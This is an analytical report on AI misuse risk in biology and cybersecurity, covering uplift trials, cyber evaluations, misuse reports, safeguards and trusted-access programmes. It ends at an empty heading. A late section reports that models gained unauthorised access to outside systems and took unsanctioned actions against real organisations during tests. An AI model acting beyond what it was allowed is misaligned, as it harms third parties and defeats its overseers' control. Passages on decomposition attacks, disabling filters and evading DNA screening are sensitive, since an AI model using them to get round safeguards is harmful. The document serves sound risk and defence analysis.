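*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured how much models help when those safeguards are absent, which is the most help that a restriction could take away from users like these.

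Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced adeno-associated virus (a gene-therapy carrier that also featured in Anthropic's tests) and measured RNA. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

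The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

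The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The group with models did better on less demanding measures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others (*P* = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That gap was statistically significant, but one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except finishing the DNA assembly.

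In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The best guess for those models and users is therefore a modest benefit, though there may be none, and a tenfold benefit is very unlikely.

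### Bad advice or untrained hands

Anthropic reported that by 2025 models could outscore specialists on written questions in the specialists' own fields, but said that such tests don't establish how useful that knowledge is in practice. One explanation for the gap between test scores and practical usefulness is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and struggle to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

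*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found another explanation in participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Many of the 56 people in the model group who were originally counted as choosing the right DNA fragments had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, most of the 56 had seemed to fail at the lab work. But only 29 people had used both the right fragments and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes.

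As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right fragments despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Some of the manual difficulty would have remained even with better advice.

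Researchers disagree about how much protection that difficulty offers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is a poor security strategy. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, even though Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, and the trial didn't test whether models help with that.

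### Newer models, easier experiments

Tests on a computer have produced much larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves. The agents had to design DNA fragments, program laboratory robots and evade the screening of DNA orders, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA with the expected sequence. An attacker would first have to get such a robot, but would then need less of the manual skill that the Boston novices lacked.

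OpenAI's newest evaluations also go beyond factual questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from academic laboratories to test how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Both test research ability more than factual knowledge, but neither measures how much a person gains from having the model.

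Few developers run human trials, which *BioTIER* (2026) describes as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The AI developer Reflection ran a small one before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, without any laboratory work, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models can suggest which is more helpful but can't establish how either compares with having no model, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

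The null result from 2025 shows only that mid-2025 models didn't turn most untrained people into competent virologists within eight weeks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share. The result doesn't establish that the models gave no help, and it is even weaker evidence about models released a year and a half later, which give better advice to users who have had more practice with them. The computer-based results can't settle the question of how much models help in late 2026 either, because they leave out the laboratory work where most of the novices failed.

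### Where Anthropic puts its models

Developers have to decide how to treat a model before better evidence arrives. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

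Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't reach CB-2. These decisions have become harder. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic said its CB-2 judgement was "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

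A CB-1 judgement covers newer models than the trial by Hong and colleagues did, and people with some technical background, so the two don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says such people may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so all their participants had little or no such experience.

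Anthropic asked expert teams to work on demanding scenarios with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. This suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis but helps them much less with choosing a plan that would work.

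These estimates rest on opinion, which is an unreliable guide to uplift. In the 2025 trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced. Comparison with a control group of experts without Mythos 5.2 would give better evidence than participants' guesses about how they would have managed without it.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed with the CB-2 decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't specified what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. MCNAIR, which conducted an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. New versions of Mythos have appeared every few months, which leaves little time for such work.

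### Measuring hacking skill

Evaluators can test cyber skills much more directly than biological ones, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from initial entry to the final goal.

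AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that a month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed AISI's other exercise of this kind in three of ten.

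The technology news site The Decoder reported that some critics thought these gains over earlier models were too small to justify limiting access. Whether they were right depends on the measure. The improvement looks moderate when measured by steps completed, since Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But complete takeovers rose from none to three in ten attempts. That increase would matter most to someone who wants to shut down a whole company, while a thief might find something worth stealing after the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 already averaged.

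Mythos Preview's advantage over rival models didn't last long. AISI judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be comparable, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. From then on, restricting Mythos Preview could deny users only what it offered beyond the safeguarded GPT-5.5. Open-weight models were following some months behind.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate, from November, was eight months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend. AISI doesn't treat the curve as a forecast, and its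 figures apply only to tasks similar to those in its narrow set.

### From test scores to attacks

We can't infer from such a score how many real attacks would succeed. The simulated networks lack some of the security of real ones, as AISI acknowledges, so taking one over shows that a model can defeat weakly protected systems. Real attacks also require many consecutive steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, and can't retry, will get through a 20-step attack only 36% of the time. A score on separate challenges can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. The gap between success on single steps and success on a whole attack shrinks if the model can retry failed steps unnoticed, so the outcome depends on how closely the defenders are watching.

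Other omissions make the tests understate the danger. AISI's ranges measure what a model does by itself, but a skilled criminal could correct its mistakes and choose easier targets. The evaluators also cap the text a model may process, at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the trend estimates, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more. Even a perfect measure of skill would leave out how many people want to attack, whom they choose, and whether they can profit from what they steal.

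### Who has used models to attack

Developers' reports of misuse cover real attackers and victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for gains in speed, scale and depth. The report has no control group, so investigators had to judge in each case what the attacker could have done without AI.

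State-backed teams already had skilled staff and their own tools. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic confidently identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number. A later operation, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Russian intelligence services could steal email long before language models, so access to a model plausibly let the same number of people attack more targets faster.

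Experienced criminals gained speed and scale too. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one case the bulk theft came only hours after the first access. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and Anthropic accepts that this kind of crime predates AI, so only part of the damage counts as marginal risk.

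The change may be greatest for individuals with fewer resources. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker and several unconnected criminals each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. If that is right, models have raised *N* as well as *p*₁, because people who could not have run such a campaign can now attempt one. But investigators can only infer how skilled an account's owner was from what the account did. Anthropic also notes that publicly available software now reproduces much of the automation these attackers used, so some of them might have been able to run their campaigns with a different model.

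None of this shows how common such attacks are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and it can observe only its own customers. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity during one year. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. That figure doesn't show how many of the banned users succeeded, or how many attackers avoided a ban.

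The public record of misuse is thinner for biology. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, the American radio station WDBO reported. Blocked attempts are evidence that *N* isn't zero, but they don't show how far the people involved would have got.

The cyber cases also fit poorly with a ranking of models by test score. All of them involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the harm those models can do, and the safeguards and vetting may have kept attackers away. But Fable had been on public sale for at most three months when the period the report covers ended, and some misuse may have gone undetected. Restricting only the most capable models would still have stopped none of the cyberattacks in the report,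 because the attackers used weaker ones.

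## What does each kind of restriction target?

A restriction helps only if it acts on something an attacker needs, and plans for reducing AI risk often leave out what that is. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks. Seven of the frameworks explicitly link each measure to a risk, two only imply a link, and four contain no link.

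### The steps from intention to harm

Someone who uses a model to cause deliberate harm usually has to get through seven steps:

- Intent: they decide to do it, whether that means extorting money from a hospital or starting an epidemic.
- Knowledge: they learn enough to make a plan, from training, books or past work.
- Access: they get the use of a model, through an account or a copy of its weights.
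- Answer: the model gives them something useful, such as a working exploit or a laboratory procedure.
- Materials or target: a biological attacker obtains DNA, cells and equipment, while a hacker finds a machine with a flaw that nobody has fixed.
- Execution: they carry out the attack.
- Response: defenders notice it, limit the damage and look for the culprit.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path into four stages: the development of a capability, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. They accept that people could map the same case in various equally valid ways. This section uses a finer division because identity checks and classifiers both act on "use" but stop different people.

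An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has a 20% chance of success, a measure that halves the chance at one step reduces the total to 10%. Another measure that halves the chance at a different step reduces it to 5%, provided the two fail independently. Measures that act on the same step are more likely to fail together. For example, a thief who steals an approved employee's password gets past both the identity check and the vetting of the employer.

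This is the reason for combining measures at different steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes training models to refuse harmful requests, limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and using AI to strengthen society's defences.

Some attackers can also skip steps. A hacker who can already write the exploit doesn't need access to a model or an answer from it, so restricting those steps only slows that hacker down. Governments can restrict the knowledge step by keeping research secret, and Anderljung and Hazell mention secrecy orders on patents as an extreme option, but nobody can withdraw the textbooks people already own.

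### Blocking the answer

Default refusals and safeguard classifiers restrict what a model will answer. They apply to everyone who uses the guarded model, and they work best against novices, who tend to ask directly and may not know how to rephrase a request. They don't affect a person's intent, materials, or use of other models.

A skilled user can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls this a decomposition attack. A model would refuse to help someone make a virus that evades the immune system, but it might explain which parts of a virus antibodies recognise, because vaccine researchers need to know that too. The attacker has to understand the subject well enough to choose the questions and combine the answers, so refusals restrict novices more than experts.

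Filters also depend on the developer running the model. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter users could disable by deleting a few lines of code.

### Checking who is asking

Identity checks target access by letting a developer compare applicants with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under trade restrictions. Someone who has handed over a passport may also be less willing to misuse the model, and if they do, the developer's records can help police find them. Neither effect is much use against a state-backed team that can supply convincing documents and doesn't fear arrest.

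Vetting an organisation goes further than an identity check, because the developer also asks what the applicant does and why it needs the capability. A lone criminal with a genuine passport would pass an identity check but would struggle to pose as a hospital's security department. Vetting doesn't stop insiders, people who already have approved or internal access and decide to abuse it.

The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and purify the spores (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). A vetting process that looks for expertise and a respectable employer would probably have approved such a person.

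Rules based on nationality or location also restrict access, but they use a person's country as a stand-in for their intentions. They are aimed mainly at foreign governments and the companies that work for them. They don't stop domestic criminals, and they block foreign hospitals and researchers who have done nothing wrong. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China proposed such a rule in October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. It would not stop a criminal inside China from using either.

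### Matching credentials to answers

Wybitul's proposal combines a check on the user with a check on the answer. A developer would work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a credential for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model begins an answer that falls into a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials and either continues the answer or explains which credential is missing.

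If a developer requires credentials only for answers that it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users gain access to more answers without losing any they already had. Stopping decomposition attacks would require restricting answers that are now freely available, which is a harder decision. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites a set of safeguard classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5%. But 0.85% is an average over all users, and the system would affect some much more than others. A virologist might need a credential for most of a day's questions, while an accountant would never need one.

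The proposal also relies on the developer sorting answers correctly. Wybitul's most ambitious idea is to train a model so that its knowledge of virology, for instance, is stored in a separate module that runs only for authorised users. An attacker who tried to avoid detection by keeping the module inactive would also lose access to that knowledge. This design is still theoretical. Existing classifiers are easier to add, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

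Wybitul acknowledges several other problems:

- Some dangerous knowledge may break down into pieces that honest researchers all need, which leaves nothing suitable to restrict.
- Many countries don't issue the relevant certificates, so their scientists could lose access.
- The system would link people's names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

The title overstates what the design can do, since a certificate shows that someone has had the right training but not what they intend to do. The scheme would be most useful against untrained people who ask clever questions and least useful against trained insiders.

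### Promote, manage or deny

A 2025 cybersecurity proposal called differential access starts from the people a developer wants to help. Under the proposal, a developer should promote access to lower-risk capabilities, for instance by publishing the model or paying for defenders to adopt it. It should manage access to medium-risk capabilities by giving different users different permissions. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as one that let a small criminal gang operate at the level of a national intelligence agency, it should deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

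To choose between these approaches, the developer first rates the model's hacking skills on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's highest rating in any area becomes its overall rating, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then considers how securely each defender could handle the model and how much damage an attack on that defender would do to others.

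Under managed access, the maker of a widely used operating system might get the model with minimal safeguards, since its patches protect many other people. A smaller security company might get help with a test exploit but not with a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the model with ordinary safeguards. Organisations that don't qualify could still benefit indirectly. In one version of the deny-by-default approach, for example, a trusted operator would keep the model and use it to test their networks.

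One merit of the scheme is that it takes into account who will repair things, which a list of banned requests does not. Its main weakness is that it uses the skill rating as a stand-in for real-world risk, which a skill test alone cannot measure. It also sets stricter requirements for defenders as models become more dangerous, so poorly defended organisations such as schools and water companies would be among the last to qualify.

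The proposal acknowledges this problem and warns of two others. Approved organisations would become valuable targets for anyone trying to steal the model. Strict limits could also create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain a comparable model elsewhere while most defenders are still waiting for one.

### Buying time

Staged release limits access temporarily, usually to give defenders a head start. The benefit comes at the response step, when an attacker reaches a system that defenders have already repaired. Staged release can therefore work even if every attacker eventually gets the model, but it does not protect against a state-backed team that already has an equally capable one.

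The choice of early users affects how far the benefit spreads. A hospital that uses early access to search its own network for flaws protects only itself. If the maker of software used in a thousand hospitals finds and patches a flaw, it can protect all of them, although each hospital still has to install the patch.

Withholding a model altogether blocks access for everyone outside the company, including defenders. The company's own staff, contractors and testing partners can still use it, and the restriction lasts only as long as the company keeps the weights from leaking.

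Other restrictions on access work only if the weights are protected from theft. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model without an identity check or a classifier, and could publish the file for everyone else. The most likely thieves are state-backed teams and insiders, because most novices couldn't steal a closely guarded file from a large company.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps do not address misuse of the model through ordinary accounts.

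### Removing the skill from the model

A developer can also make the model itself worse at a dangerous task by removing relevant material from its training. This too acts on the answer, but without a filter, so it still works after people download the weights. That makes the method especially attractive to developers of open-weight models.

Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks the model learned from by trial and error, but kept the model's general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyber-related data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model,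 Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's 57.2-percentage-point gain over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw uses the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. It met that goal, at least among open models, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, above the released version of K3.1 Pro and below the uncut one. The cuts therefore lowered the best score an attacker could get from these open models from 90.5% to 85.7%. That drop of 4.8 points is about half the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score.

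Defenders lose the skill too. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The released version will be somewhat worse at this. A well-funded team could also try to restore the skill by training the downloaded model on its own hacking data. Removing a skill after training is no easier. Wybitul cites research finding that many methods for doing this, known as unlearning, hide the knowledge without removing it.

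Even so, reducing the skill may be the more dependable choice for an open model, because Kimi K3's refusals gave little protection. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the American standards agency, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks. The model's limited ability held it back. On the 32-step simulated attack that AISI uses, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

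The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If a developer trains its model on a rival's answers, and the rival's classifiers block answers about exploits, the new model will have fewer examples to learn from. A company's classifiers might therefore limit the skills of other companies' models as well as what its own users can get from its model, but this is still a hypothesis.

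### Choke points outside the model

Many attacks need something no model can supply. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a newly designed toxin is dangerous only if someone can produce and distribute it. Export controls on chemical weapons therefore focus more on the ingredients than on information about toxicity.

Synthetic DNA is a possible choke point in biology. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping it. This screening targets the materials step, and it works the same way whether the customer got help from a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It does not stop anyone who already has the pathogen or owns a machine for making DNA, which would include some state laboratories and insiders. Screening also has to keep up with AI agents like those in ABC-Bench, which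 were good at evading it.

Software has fewer choke points of this kind. Chin notes that a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, so there may be no supplier to turn the attacker away. The nearest equivalent is faster patching. Once a hospital has fixed a flaw, nobody can use it to get in, whatever model they have. But a patch doesn't stop a thief who tricks an employee into giving up a password, or a state-backed team that knows of a flaw nobody else has found.

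### Which measures reach which actors

The table summarises these differences. Its entries are judgements about what each measure can reach when it works as designed, before anyone finds a jailbreak or a substitute. "Partly" means the measure reaches only some of these actors, or only some of what they could do.

| Measure | Step | Novices | Skilled individuals | State-backed teams | Insiders | AI acting without being told to |
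|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Answer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Identity checks | Access, response | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Vetting of organisations | Access | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Nationality or location rules | Access | If foreign | If foreign | If foreign | If foreign | No |
| Staged release with a head start | Access, response | For a time | For a time | For a time | No | Partly |
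| Withholding the model | Access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protecting weights from theft | Access | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Removing dangerous training material | Answer | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| DNA synthesis screening | Materials | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Faster patching | Target | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Novices are the easiest to reach, since nearly every measure affects them. Insiders are much harder, because most access restrictions are designed to let people like them in. Unlike the others, the last column covers harm that an AI system causes without any human intending it.

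### When the model goes beyond its instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), one of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly left them connected.

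AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Vetting users would have prevented none of this, because the people running the tests worked for the developers, a partner that Anthropic had chosen, or a government institute, and vetting approves people like these. Chin's classification of safety measures reflects the same limit, listing customer checks only among the measures against intentional harm. Withholding the models from release would not have helped either, because two of them, the one at OpenAI and an internal research model at Anthropic, had not been released.

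Other measures could have helped. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. In AISI's most serious case, an alert volunteer on a software project rejected the harmful code that a model had submitted. Checking submitted code is ordinary good security and would have worked just as well against a human attacker.

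In these incidents, the models were working on hacking exercises without their normal safeguards, and some of AISI's tasks wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But security professionals who test networks by attacking them do give models that instruction, and they are among the main users the vetting programmes admit.

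Approval can even increase this risk, because approved users often get a model with fewer classifiers. Mythos 5 ran without cyber safeguards for Anthropic's approved partners as well as its testers, and in August the company was preparing safety practices for those partners too. Newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A developer that relaxes safeguards for a trusted customer therefore still needs to monitor the model and limit which systems it can reach.

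## What does approving users one by one achieve?

A web server's maintainer and a thief can send a model the same request. Under individual access approval, the developer therefore checks who someone is before relaxing its safeguards for them, and then monitors what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for their models' hacking skills. By late 2026, the two companies followed similar steps but asked for different evidence.

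### How OpenAI admits users

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with an invitation-only route for teams that wanted more permissive models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the first organisations to join. By May the programme had three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less. The current Blue and Red tiers date from August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

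OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level changed, using a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The user first asked for a working exploit. The standard model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. The model for approved defenders wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asked for an attack on a live website, giving its address but no information about who owned it. The approved defenders' model refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and tried it on the test server.

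To get Daybreak Blue today, an individual must be an adult with a paid subscription. They first turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables password sign-in, and register a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy. They then verify their identity, and OpenAI reviews the request. OpenAI introduced the account-security rule in June for individual members using its most permissive models, and gave existing individual members until 1 October to meet the current requirements, including the key.

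Applicants can pass the identity check and still be refused access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one applicant complained that OpenAI turned them away without giving a reason, even though the check had succeeded. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. OpenAI doesn't let its support staff overturn such decisions or give details of the checks behind them.

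OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The owner of the company's account applies, a verification firm may check the business, and OpenAI then assesses whether the organisation is suitable. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security skills and planned work, and it considers how much the applicant could improve other people's security. Daybreak Red needs a separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further one, and by default its API accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

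Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on the reduced safeguards for chosen users or projects. Even then, OpenAI's policies forbid any use without the target's permission, and some requests still fail. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests high-risk behaviour. Members can lose access without misusing anything. For example, an individual who turns off Advanced Account Security may have to verify their identity again and go through a new review.

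### How Anthropic admits users

Anthropic started two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It started with about 50 members, according to Tomolia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The Cyber Verification Program was for everyone else who did security work. It launched with Claude Opus 4.7 and that model's new restrictions, according to the security tester Helton (2026) in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*.

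In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger van de Meer (2026) described applying in September after a classifier interrupted a session in which he had planned nothing offensive. He showed photo identification, filled in a form about his work and supplied public evidence, including his blog. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviewed the application.

In an approval email from that month, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted its default blocks only for the uses the applicant had described, and only for one account. The company continued to monitor the account and to block work on ransomware, mass data theft and the servers that attackers use to control hacked machines.

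In October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members will move into the highest tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work permitted | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on networks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
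| Main evidence | Verified identity or business, description of work | Accreditation, certified testers or records of past work | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the Red Team tier is not enough |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. For all three tiers, organisations must attest to security controls, such as replacing, at least every seven days, the keys that give software access to the model. Members of the two higher tiers must also run background checks on staff. Anthropic keeps data from most members to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what its automated systems flag. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

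### Biology has separate gates

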